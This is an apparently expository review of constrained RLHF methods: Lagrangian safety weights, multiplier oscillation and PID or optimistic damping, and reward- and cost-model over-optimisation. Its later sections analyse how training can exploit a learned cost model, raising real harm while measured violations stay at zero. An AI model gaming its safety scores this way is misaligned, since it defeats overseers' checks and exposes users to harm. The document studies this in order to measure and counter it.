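L is the largest variance of the safety score divided by β. The error approaches zero as ν does, but slowly because of the square root. If scores go up to 10, λ* is 1, β is 0.1, the largest variance is 9 and ν is only 0.01, the duality gap is at most about 0.2, but the bound on the error in the safety score is 6 points. The theorem explains why the approach can work with a good enough network, but it doesn't guarantee much precision for a real one.

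Zhang and colleagues tested the one-shot approach on Alpaca-7B, using the reward and cost models from the first round of Safe RLHF. They set targets for raising the average safety score 3 to 9 points above the reference model's. The one-shot models tended to fall short of the smaller targets and overshoot the larger ones.

Their own method, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), starts with the one-shot weight and then alternates between retraining the model and correcting λ. To measure the safety score for each correction, it samples 64 responses to each of 600 prompts. CAID came closer to all the targets than the one-shot method did, and gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

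The correction to λ probably explains only part of this. In one run with a target of 9, the safety score improved by 5.38 points after one iteration and by 11.30 after two, while the gain in helpfulness fell from 11.40 to 6.55. The step size was 0.0005, so even a shortfall of 9 points would have changed λ by only 0.0045 from its starting value of 0.823. A change that small is unlikely to have doubled the safety improvement. A more plausible cause is the extra training at nearly the same weight, which a one-shot model could also have received.

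### A weight chosen for sampling

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies the same calculation without training the language model. Its method, LARA, estimates λ* from a small set of prompts. The model then writes several responses to each new prompt, and LARA picks the one with the highest r − λ*c.

For Llama 3.2-3B, the estimate of λ* was 0.6. As the theory predicts, responses exceeded the cost threshold at lower weights, while at higher weights they met it but were less helpful. Tests with Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, because the cost model learned only from comparisons, which do not fix a zero point.

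The theory also guarantees that the estimate of λ* becomes accurate as the number of prompts and responses grows, but this guarantee is very weak in practice. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1 and β is 1, the formula requires about 240 million responses per prompt to bring one of its error terms below 0.1. The experiments used far fewer, so the better evidence for LARA is that its estimated weight gave results near the threshold on test prompts. New kinds of prompt could still change the right weight, so as a precaution the paper suggests estimating λ repeatedly on resampled prompts and using one of the higher estimates.

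Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both the learned scores and GPT-4o-mini. This does not show that an adaptive multiplier is better than a calculated weight, because Safe RLHF also changed the language model, while LARA can only choose among responses that the original model generates.

The learned scores changed considerably with λ, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the selected responses were nearly the same with no penalty, λ* and a weight of 2. Across all methods and weights, GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge the two qualities into one, and recommends the learned scores for measuring the trade-off. But LARA selects responses using similar learned scores, so some of the changes in the learned scores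 may also reflect differences that only a cost model would detect.

### Protection during training

The objection that a fixed weight does not prevent violations during training also applies to an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier often starts low and rises only after the measured cost exceeds the threshold, so early in training the agent may face a weaker penalty than a suitable fixed weight would impose.

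*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) reports an example in which the controller at first followed power demand closely and violated its safety constraints. It stayed within them later in training, after its multipliers had grown. Spoor and colleagues similarly describe Lagrangian methods as approaching the limit over time without strictly enforcing it during training. Ray and colleagues' objection is a better argument for methods that try to keep every update within the limit, such as Constrained Policy Optimization, than for adaptive multipliers.

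The objection matters less for a chatbot that answers stored prompts during training. A robot that hits someone while learning has already injured them, whereas the chatbot's harmful responses go only to the scoring networks and the project's own staff. The objection matters more when a language model can take real actions while it learns.

### Saturation without an adaptive multiplier

Once a policy is safe enough, an adaptive multiplier can fall towards zero, while an ordinary fixed penalty keeps rewarding lower costs. However, the multiplier depends only on the average cost. In the three-response example, the refusal and the careful answer both count as safe, so replacing one with the other doesn't improve safety. But their costs differ by 1.5, so any positive λ favors the refusal. The best policy gives about 14 refusals for every 100 careful answers without a cost penalty, and about 32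 at the constrained optimum.

Rectified Policy Optimization avoids this by replacing each response's cost c with max(0, c). In the example, a fixed weight of 2 on the rectified cost gives 0.6% harmful answers, 87.6% careful answers and 11.8% refusals. With the original costs, cutting harmful answers to about 1% requires a λ of 1.4, which raises refusals to 52%. Saturation is therefore a good reason to use a threshold, which a fixed penalty can also include.

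Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also combine a threshold with a fixed weight, but they apply the threshold to the average. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises:

R(π) − λ max(0, C(π) − d)

The training objective includes the usual KL penalty and a cost term that is zero when the average cost is within the limit. There is no multiplier to update during training.

Optimisation theory calls this an exact penalty, because a large enough finite weight gives the same optimum as the constraint. In the example, any λ of at least 0.56 would be large enough. This weakens the objection that the right weight is impossible to know in advance, since the designer needs only a weight that is high enough. The optimum would still contain 22% harmful answers, because the penalty applies to the average.

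Pandit and colleagues state a theorem that does not depend on λ*. If rewards lie between −R and R and the penalty weight is at least R/ε, the optimal policy for the penalised objective earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum, and its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. Their proof assumes that the constrained optimum has a non-negative average reward. Without that assumption, the penalised optimum can earn up to 2R more than the constrained one, so the weight has to be at least 2R/ε.

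The guarantee is loose at practical weights. If R is 10 and λ is 30, the excess could be as large as 0.33 with the extra assumption or 0.67 without it, and their cost model's scores only run from 0 to 1. Pandit and colleagues say they use a moderate weight in practice and do not calculate it from R.

High weights also cause problems that the theory does not predict. With λ fixed at 30, all the responses in one test scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. One likely reason is that training estimates the average cost from small batches. Whenever a batch happens to exceed the limit, a weight of 30 pushes the model strongly towards safety, even if its true average is within the limit.

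In the same experiment, a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10 left many answers to jailbreak prompts (requests written to get around safety training) in the unsafe region. This is weak evidence against adaptation, because the fixed weight was also at least three times as large as the multiplier. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that the right λ depends on the task and suggest looking for stable ways to adapt it.

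Their most useful experiment separates the penalty from CS-RLHF's new cost model. People judged the responses of four models:

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adaptive multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

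The fixed penalty did better on safety with both cost models, by 6.3 percentage points with the old one and 18.3 with the new one. A difference in scale could explain some of the larger gain. The new model's scores lie between 0 and 1, so the excess cost that raises the multiplier λ is always less than 1 if the limit is above zero. If the learning rate for λ stayed the same as for the Safe RLHF cost model, whose scores cover a much wider range, λ may have risen too slowly. The prompts also came from Pandit and colleagues' own dataset, which they designed around the older cost model's weaknesses. Still, the experiment shows that good results don't require an adaptive multiplier.

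### Adaptive weights against the best fixed ones

If duality held exactly and training always found the optimum, an adaptive multiplier could at most match the best fixed weight. In practice, the adaptive multiplier sometimes does better.

Spoor and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive penalty weights using ten random seeds. For each task, they plotted the average return and cost against the fixed weight and treated the weight at which the cost reached 25 as the best. PPO with an ordinary adaptive multiplier matched the best fixed weight on the Circle and Goal tasks and did better on Button and Push. A more elaborate update rule, which also responds to how quickly the cost is changing, needed careful tuning and was not consistently better than the ordinary one. In a March 2026 revision, they concluded that none of the three approaches was consistently the best.

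They attribute the adaptive multiplier's advantage on Button and Push to a very different learning process. A low penalty early on may let a robot learn how to press buttons or push boxes before it has to be careful. With a high penalty from the start, it may learn to avoid hazards by hardly moving, and never discover the task's rewards. In the power-plant study, adaptive multipliers also led to fewer and smaller violations than the fixed weights tested, one of which was fairly large.

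This benefit may be smaller for language models. A robot's policy starts untrained, but a language model can already answer questions before this stage of training, and the KL penalty helps preserve that ability. The order in which the model encounters reward and cost may therefore matter less, although no experiment here tests this directly.

The main comparison for language models comes from Dai and colleagues. In the first round of Safe RLHF, they trained Alpaca-7B with fixed penalty weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare the results with the original model. Weights of 0.5 or less improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the adaptive multiplier did better than both.

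The results at the high and low weights show how much the choice of weight matters, which fits the argument that a designer cannot just guess it. It is less clear that adaptation explains the advantage over fixed weights of 1 and 2. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value would have had the same optimum, and Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 0.5 and 1 or between 1 and 2. They also appear to have run each weight only once, so chance could explain a modest difference.

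The KL penalty also complicates the comparison. Safe RLHF divides by 1 + λ, which keeps the KL penalty from being outweighed as λ grows, but the formula that Dai and colleagues give for the fixed weights omits this division. If their code followed the formula, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty almost irrelevant, which may have contributed to the poor results at high weights.

The choice of judge also matters. If GPT-4 conflates helpfulness and harmlessness, as GPT-4o-mini seems to, a model with generally better answers could win on both without balancing them better. A fairer test would be to calculate λ* in advance, train several models with that fixed weight and several with an adaptive multiplier, and have people judge the results.

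The clearest practical advantage of an adaptive multiplier is that it finds a suitable weight in a single training run. Dai and colleagues needed seven runs to explore fixed weights and would have had to repeat them for each new cost model. They say earlier methods that combine several scores, such as the one used for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, are slow to adapt to new applications because the weights must be adjusted by hand. Estimating λ* from the reference model's responses also avoids the repeated runs, so language models now have a third option besides an adaptive multiplier and trial and error.

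## How the multiplier moves during training

In theory, an adaptive multiplier settles at λ*, the weight that matches the constraint, but it often overshoots. The standard update repeatedly adds a multiple of the excess cost to λ, so λ is a running total of past violations. It peaks when the cost has just fallen back to the limit, and this pushes the policy to become more cautious than the constraint requires. λ then falls gradually, and by the time it is low enough, the cost may already be heading back over the limit.

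### The smallest example

Suppose a policy has a single adjustable number, x, which is also its reward. Its cost is x − 1 and the threshold is 0, so the best choice is x = 1. The Lagrangian is x − λ(x − 1), and training changes the two quantities at these rates:

rate of change of x = 1 − λ

rate of change of λ = α(x − 1)

Here α is the multiplier's learning rate. Both rates are zero only when x = 1 and λ = 1. If α is 1 and training starts at x = 1.5 and λ = 1, the pair moves as follows:

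| Point in the cycle | x | Cost | λ | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | λ rises, because the cost is over the limit |
| One quarter | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | x keeps falling, because λ is above 1 |
| Half | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | λ falls, because the cost is under the limit |
| Three quarters | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | x rises, because λ is below 1 |
| Full cycle | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | The cycle starts again |

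The cost peaks at the start and λ peaks a quarter of a cycle later. To see that this never stops, write e for x − 1, e′ for its rate of change and e″ for the rate of change of e′. Since e′ = 1 − λ, the two rules combine into:

e″ = −αe

This is the equation for a weight on a spring without friction. Each cycle lasts 2π/√α units of time, and the swings never get smaller. Over a full cycle, x and λ both average exactly 1, so the average of all the policies in the run would be right, but the policy at the end of training could be anywhere on the cycle.

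*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyses problems of this linear kind. With finite steps, updating both quantities simultaneously moves them slightly further from the solution each time, so the cycle becomes an outward spiral.

### Adding friction

Friction stops a real spring, and a change to the multiplier's update can have the same effect:

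rate of change of λ = α(x − 1) + k × (rate of change of the cost)

The cost changes at the same rate as x, so the combined equation becomes:

e″ + ke′ + αe = 0

The middle term damps the oscillation. While the cost is falling, the new term holds λ down, so λ has less far to fall later. With α = 1 and k = 0.5, each swing is about a fifth as large as the one a full cycle earlier. With the same α and k at 2 or more, λ does not oscillate.

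Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, derived the general version from a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr. For a policy with many parameters θ, it is:

θ″ + (A + k ∇C ∇Cᵀ) θ′ + α(C − d) ∇C = 0, where A = −∇²R + λ∇²C

∇C is the direction in which the cost rises fastest, and ∇²R and ∇²C describe how reward and cost curve. Without the k term, this curvature is the only source of friction, and adding the k term never reduces the friction. In the smallest example, reward and cost are straight lines, so A is zero.

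### PID control on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues took their remedy from control engineering. A PID controller adjusts a machine using the current error (the proportional term), the sum of past errors (integral) and the speed at which the error is changing (derivative). The standard multiplier is an integral controller. Their version sets:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess cost + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise in cost)

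The proportional term here is the friction term from the example, because if λ contains a multiple of the cost, its rate of change contains the same multiple of the cost's rate of change. The derivative term responds only when the cost rises, so it can slow a rise without slowing a fall.

They tested this on Safety Gym, where integral control alone led to oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. On the level 1 Button task with the Doggo robot, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the example. With K_I at 0.01, adding a K_P of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits tested, from 50 to 200, and the robot still earned good rewards.

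A faster multiplier also reduces oscillation. On the level 2 Goal task with Doggo, raising K_I made the swings in cost shorter and smaller until they disappeared, but the return declined. The smallest example behaves similarly. If training starts at x = 1 with λ at 0, x overshoots by 1/√α, which is 10 when α is 0.01 and 1 when α is 1. But for a given swing in cost, the swing in λ is proportional to √α. Stooke and colleagues attribute the lost return to such swings in λ. On the Button task with K_I at 0.1, the multiplier jumped between extremes, so the policy trained almost entirely on reward at some updates and almost entirely on cost at others. With proportional control and a moderate K_I, λ stayed fairly steady, and the robot could keep learning its task.

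They measured safety over a whole run by adding up the excess cost at every update. Proportional control reduced this total on all four tasks they compared, for K_I values up to nearly 0.1, with four runs per setting, so the learning rate mattered less. Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot on the Button task, though their analysis suggests that it can cause instability.

### The units of reward and cost

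If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but λ* becomes ten times larger. A controller with unchanged settings then behaves as if they were all ten times smaller. Stooke and colleagues demonstrated this by scaling the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on the level 1 Goal task with the Point robot, and the three versions learned very differently.

They fixed this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's. At λ = 1, reward and cost then influence the policy equally, whatever their units. With this correction, the three versions learned almost identically, and 1 became a natural starting value for λ.

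This result should matter more for language models, whose learned scores have no natural unit. In the smallest example, doubling every cost affects the cycle as much as quadrupling the learning rate, because the cost enters twice, once when it changes λ and again when λ changes the policy. A new cost model can therefore make λ move faster or slower even if the developers change no settings. Safe RLHF's update formulas do not correct for the scale of the costs.

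### Tuning the controller

PID control has three settings instead of one, which makes it harder to tune, as Spoor and colleagues found. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also criticize PID for being highly sensitive to its settings, and say that good values for one task rarely suit another. Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, two members of the team, also worked on Safe RLHF.

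Their alternative is active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats everything that moves the cost, apart from λ, as a single unknown disturbance, estimates that disturbance from the observed costs, and sets λ to cancel it. It also uses a moving target that starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly. For a robot that starts at a steady 100 unsafe steps per episode with a limit of 25, the target would fall gradually from 100 to 25, so λ would not have to remove the whole excess immediately.

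The final formula is close to PID control of the gap between the cost and this moving target, with one new setting that links the three PID gains. Zhang and colleagues report up to 74% fewer violations than existing methods, with violations up to 89% smaller. They also prove that the system stays stable if the new setting is above a minimum value. Calculating that minimum requires bounds on how the disturbance behaves, which nobody knows for a neural network in training, so choosing the setting still takes some trial and error.

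*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) connects the proportional term to the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 and adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation. In the smallest example, a penalty of (k/2)(x − 1)² changes the rate of x to 1 − λ − k(x − 1), and the combined equation is again e″ + ke′ + αe = 0.

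The two methods provably produce identical policies at every step if the constraint is an equality and the starting values match. For an inequality such as C ≤ d, the paths can differ, but the two methods can settle at the same solutions, including some where the standard multiplier can never settle.

The proof also gives some guidance on tuning the proportional term. Near a solution, a large enough value removes the oscillation completely, but too large a value makes the problem ill-conditioned, which can slow training. Because the right value depends on the solution, it is unknown in advance. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien therefore suggest using the schedules that engineers already use to adjust the squared penalty.

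The equivalence holds only when the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps, only the first matches the augmented Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues took several policy steps per update, so the proof helps explain their robot experiments but does not strictly cover them.

### What Safe RLHF does with λ

Stooke and colleagues divided the training objective by 1 + λ, because a large λ can otherwise change the policy too much. Reward then has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which always add up to 1. At λ = 9, for example, the weights are 10% and 90%. Safe RLHF uses the same division.

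The problem persists in methods without this correction. In *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train controllers for self-driving vehicles. They attribute unstable Lagrangian training to policy gradients that grow in proportion to λ, and replace the multiplier with a variable that changes the gradient's direction without making it larger. They report more stable training than with Lagrangian methods.

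Dividing the policy update by 1 + λ keeps it to a reasonable size but does not damp the oscillation. In the simplest example, the rate of change of x becomes (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which slows the cycle without shrinking it.

Safe RLHF's rule for λ itself is less conventional. Dai and colleagues update its logarithm:

ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ × (average cost − threshold)

The logarithm ensures that λ stays positive. The last row of the table shows how λ changes from its starting value after one update in which the average cost is one point over the threshold:

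| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| λ after one update | 1.010 | 0.510 | 1.041 |

For small changes, the rule adds about αλ² times the excess cost to λ, so λ moves slowly when it is low and quickly when it is high. If λ had fallen to 0.1 in the third round and the average cost then stayed one point over the threshold, λ would need about 225 updates to climb back to 1, compared with about 23 under the ordinary rule with the same learning rate. A small λ therefore responds slowly to changes in harm, although Dai and colleagues say that the multiplier rapidly reflects any change. Resetting λ at the start of each round limits the problem.

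This is still integral control, with no proportional or derivative term. Dai and colleagues also estimate the average cost with a moving average, which reduces noise but adds a delay. The delay counteracts friction, so in the smallest example, replacing the current cost with a moving average turns the endless cycle into a growing one. Stooke and colleagues smoothed only the proportional and derivative terms, and their integral term used each new cost estimate directly.

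Dai and colleagues published a curve of λ and the average cost for the first round only. They write that λ decreases once the model satisfies the constraint, and they do not mention oscillation.

### Does the KL penalty act as friction?

Language-model training has a possible source of friction that the robot experiments lacked. Suppose that the smallest example includes a charge of (κ/2)(x − x₀)² for moving x away from its starting value x₀, as a rough stand-in for the KL penalty. The rate of x becomes 1 − λ − κ(x − x₀), and the combined equation is:

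e″ + κe′ + αe = 0

The KL penalty has the same effect as the proportional term. Its curvature becomes part of A in the general equation, which suggests that the penalty damps the multiplier's oscillations in language-model training. This is an inference from the damping equation, and none of these papers reports it as a result. Li and colleagues do confirm that the KL penalty makes the policy's objective strongly concave (curved downward in every direction) if the policy can represent any distribution.

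They also show that this curvature is not always enough. In their test problem, a policy chooses between two responses, one of which earns a reward of 1 but may appear at most 30% of the time. The reference model already chooses it 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model itself. With a KL weight β of 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both policy and multiplier, the standard method never settled.

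The large steps explain this. A linear approximation near the solution shows that simultaneous updates settle only if:

β > (step size of λ) × (variance of the cost)

The variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so β would have to be above 0.126. Keeping β at 0.05 and using a multiplier step below about 0.24 would also have worked. The KL penalty provides some damping in this problem, but too little to counteract the outward push of such large steps.

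The same approximation gives a rough idea of how stable Safe RLHF was. Its β was 0.1, and near λ = 1 its rule behaves like an ordinary update with a step size of α. For stability, the variance of the cost scores across responses to the same prompt would have to be below 10 in the first round and below 2.5 in the third. The delay from the moving average makes the real limits stricter, and a neural network trained with PPO only loosely resembles the idealised policy in the formula. Still, the third round was probably closer to instability than the first, because its multiplier moved four times as fast.

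### Twenty steps of PD-DPO

Du and colleagues provide a second published curve of λ. Their method, primal-dual DPO (PD-DPO), saves memory by training two models where Safe RLHF trains three. It works as follows:

1. A copy of the language model trains on helpfulness comparisons with ordinary DPO. Call the result π_r. Its probabilities, compared with the reference model's, now contain the information that a reward model would provide.
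2. For a given λ, the new policy π trains on harmfulness comparisons. The method predicts these comparisons from the two models' probabilities, with no separate cost model:

P(y₁ is more harmful than y₂) = σ( [h(y₁) − h(y₂)] / λ ), where h(y) = β log [ π_r(y | x) / π(y | x) ]

3. The method estimates the average cost of the new policy's responses. It raises λ if this is over the threshold and lowers it otherwise, keeping λ between zero and a fixed ceiling.
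4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat K times.

The formula in step 2 follows from the best policy for a fixed λ. If a response is much less likely under that policy than under π_r, it must have a high cost, because only the cost could have reduced its probability.

Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the reward shortfall and constraint violation of a policy drawn at random from all K rounds shrink in proportion to 1/√K. In the smallest example too, the average over the run is right, but the last policy may not be.

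They first trained a model with λ fixed at 2 and then let λ adapt for 20 steps. λ rose while the average cost was above the threshold and fell once it was below. This matches the first half of the cycle in the smallest example, but a well-damped approach to λ* would start the same way. Twenty steps are too few to tell whether λ would have settled or dropped too far.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues' own method is more stable by design. Their optimistic primal-dual algorithm predicts the next policy and λ, then uses these predictions to correct the updates. They prove that the last policy approaches the constrained optimum, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor at each step. This matters because developers release the last model or one close to it, not an average of all the models in the run.

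The proof assumes that at least one policy stays strictly within the limit, that the scores are bounded, that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability, and that the policy can represent any distribution. For a neural network, training is guaranteed to end up in a neighbourhood of the optimum. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the approximation errors and on the minimum probability, which is extremely small for long responses.

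The version that Li and colleagues tested on a language model is simpler. The policy trains with PPO, and only the multiplier's update looks ahead. Where the standard method uses the latest gradient g_t, theirs uses:

2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1})

The first term on the right is the usual integral update, and the second is a proportional term. Apart from its use of the logarithm of λ, this is the remedy Stooke and colleagues used on robots six years earlier. But Li and colleagues make the proportional term much weaker, giving it the same weight as the integral term, whereas Stooke and colleagues set K_P to 100 times K_I in the experiment that damped Doggo's oscillations.

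One experiment compared an optimistic method with the standard method by training Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. The optimistic method met the constraint and kept competitive rewards, while the standard method ended with worse safety scores. The experiment used large steps to make the standard method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the multiplier's was between 12.5 and 50 times Safe RLHF's. The experiment shows that a language model's multiplier can become unstable, but not that it does at normal settings. The paper's main text does not report the number of training steps or random seeds.

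### Are language-model runs long enough to oscillate?

Stooke and colleagues ran 104 copies of the environment in parallel and updated λ after every 128 time steps, or about 3,000 times in a run of 40 million steps. The first round of Safe RLHF used about 5,300 prompts with two responses each over three epochs, for a total of around 32,000 responses. At 16 responses per GPU on the eight GPUs that Du and colleagues mention, that allows at most about 250 updates.

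| | Stooke and colleagues | Safe RLHF, round 1 | PD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates of λ | About 3,000 | Probably 250 or fewer | 20 |
| Basis of each cost estimate | About 13 finished episodes | Moving average of cost-model scores | Average over a window of 128 responses |
| Runs | Four per setting in the main comparisons | One reported | One reported per threshold |

The number of updates matters only relative to the length of a cycle. Near λ = 1, a cycle in Safe RLHF would last about 2π/√(αs) updates without damping, where s is how much the average cost falls per update when λ is too high by 1. A full cycle would fit into the first round only if s were at least 0.06, or 6 points per 100 updates. That would be fast, given that the threshold moved by only 3 points between rounds. In the third round, which had a higher learning rate and four epochs, 0.8 points per 100 updates would be enough,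 so a curve of λ from that round would have been far more informative than the one from the first.

Noise can also hide small oscillations or look like them. If the costs of single responses have a standard deviation of 3.5, an average over 128 responses has a standard error of about 0.3. Cost estimates in robotics are noisy too, but a regular cycle is easier to see over thousands of updates and four runs per setting.

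The published language-model runs are too short and too few to show whether the oscillations seen in robotics also occur at normal settings. The lack of reported oscillation could mean that the KL penalty damps it, but it could equally mean that the runs stopped before completing a cycle. A proper test would need several thousand updates, a few random seeds, and a comparison of different KL weights. It would also need to check the learned costs against fresh human labels, because the longer a policy trains against a learned cost, the more likely λ is to be responding to errors in that cost.

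Even if oscillation occurs, a chatbot's developers can save the model at regular intervals, measure each version's average cost on new prompts, and release one that meets the limit.

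## When training exploits the cost model

Picking a version whose measured cost meets the limit is safe only if the cost model scores that version's responses correctly. A cost model learns from earlier models' responses. Constrained training then shifts the language model toward responses with low scores, including harmful ones that the cost model scores too low.

### Measured cost and true cost

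Write c for how harmful a response really is and ĉ for the cost model's score. For any policy π:

E_π[c] = E_π[ĉ] + E_π[c − ĉ]

For the responses that π gives now, the true average cost is the measured average plus the cost model's average error. The constraint limits only the measured average. The cost model's accuracy on a test set describes its errors on responses from earlier policies, and the average error on current responses can grow as π changes.

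In Safety Gym, the cost is defined as what the simulator reports, so the measurement error is zero for every policy and λ responds to the true cost. With a learned cost, λ cannot correct errors in the measurement. If a language model shifts towards harmful responses that the cost model scores as harmless, the average measured cost drops, λ falls, and helpfulness gets more weight while harm increases.

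Chittepu and colleagues added a statistical test to Safe RLHF that makes the measured average cost more certain. The measurements still come from a learned cost model, so the test does not help when training exploits that model.

A high λ can even make the problem worse. Let e = c − ĉ be the amount by which the cost model underestimates a response. The quantity that training maximises is then:

r − λĉ = r − λc + λe

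If the cost model underestimates a response's harm by e points, training therefore raises its reward by λe. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy makes that response exp(λe/β) times as likely as an equally helpful and harmful one that the cost model scores correctly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.1, an underestimate of half a point makes it about 150 times as likely.

### An invented example

Suppose a language model has 1,000 candidate responses, 500 harmful and 500 safe. The cost model classifies 90% of each group correctly, so it passes 50 harmful responses and 450 safe ones. A policy that samples uniformly from the 500 responses that pass has no measured violations, but 10% of its responses are harmful.

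Now suppose further training makes each missed harmful response five times as likely as each safe one. The harmful share becomes (50 × 5) / (50 × 5 + 450), or about 36%:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Measured violations | 0% | 0% |
| Responses that are really harmful | 10% | 36% |
| Cost model's accuracy on the policy's responses | 90% | 64% |
| Cost model's accuracy on the original 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

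A small difference in reward could cause this shift. With β at 0.1, if two passing responses have the same measured cost, a reward 0.16 points higher makes one five times as likely as the other. Harmful answers could easily earn that much more reward, because a full answer to a dangerous question often scores as more helpful than a refusal.

### Over-optimisation of learned scores

Researchers have studied this process mainly in reward models, where they call it over-optimisation. The learned score keeps improving while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

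*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model stood in for human judges. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" models on its preferences, then optimised a language model's responses against a proxy. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

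They expressed the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the fitted formulas were:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. In the second, the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

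Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger model did not over-optimise more.

Gao and colleagues also analysed what happens if the proxy's only fault is random noise. When quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, selecting for a high score delivers only part of the apparent gain:

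true gain = apparent gain × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

The true reward still rises, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall in the gold score. But such noise can make a violated constraint look satisfied. Suppose the average cost starts at 2 and the noise has the same variance as the true cost. When selection has lowered the measured average to −2, the true average has fallen only to 0. The measured average is then well below a threshold of −1, although the true average is one point above it.

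Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that errors grow during training. The team trained Alpaca-7B against proxies that had learned from a gold model, then sorted the responses by whether they contained any token that was implausible at that point, given the proxy's training data. The proxy agreed with the gold model's preference 75.91% of the time on responses without such tokens, but only 58.10% of the time on responses with them, which is not far above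 guessing. Responses with implausible tokens became more common as training continued.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far training can safely go with a given amount of data. In their theoretical model, response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s. The data contain M comparisons, a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt, and the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point. The gain is then at most:

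s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The data contain no information about the quality of any other response, so a policy can at most pick the best relevant response among those compared. The expected maximum of N normal variables grows only like the square root of log N.

Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the square-root-of-a-logarithm form fitted well. This form implies that the benefit of more data grows slowly. If p is 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 supports a KL budget only about 23% larger and raises the maximum gain by about 11%.

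These four studies measured helpfulness or general quality, not harm. Cost models are probably vulnerable too, since they are the same kind of network and learn partly from the same kind of comparisons. A threshold should reduce the pressure on them, because λ shrinks once the measured average cost is below the threshold. But training still favors higher-reward responses among those that pass, as in the invented example, so a cost model's errors can matter even when λ is zero.

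### Constraints on the reward models

One response to over-optimisation is to constrain the learned scores themselves. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, defined a "proxy point" as the value at which raising a learned score further starts to lower true quality. Their method finds the proxy points and trains the model to reach them without going past:

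1. PPO trains a language model on one score alone, without a KL penalty. A separate evaluation tracks quality throughout.
2. Quality rises and then falls, and the score at the peak is that score's proxy point.
3. If there are several scores, they may be correlated, so their separate peaks may not be the best combination. The researchers fit a surface that predicts quality from all the scores together and take its highest point.
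4. The final training run keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring each score to equal its value at that point.

Each score has its own multiplier, which can become negative. Training then pushes a score back down if it rises past its proxy point.

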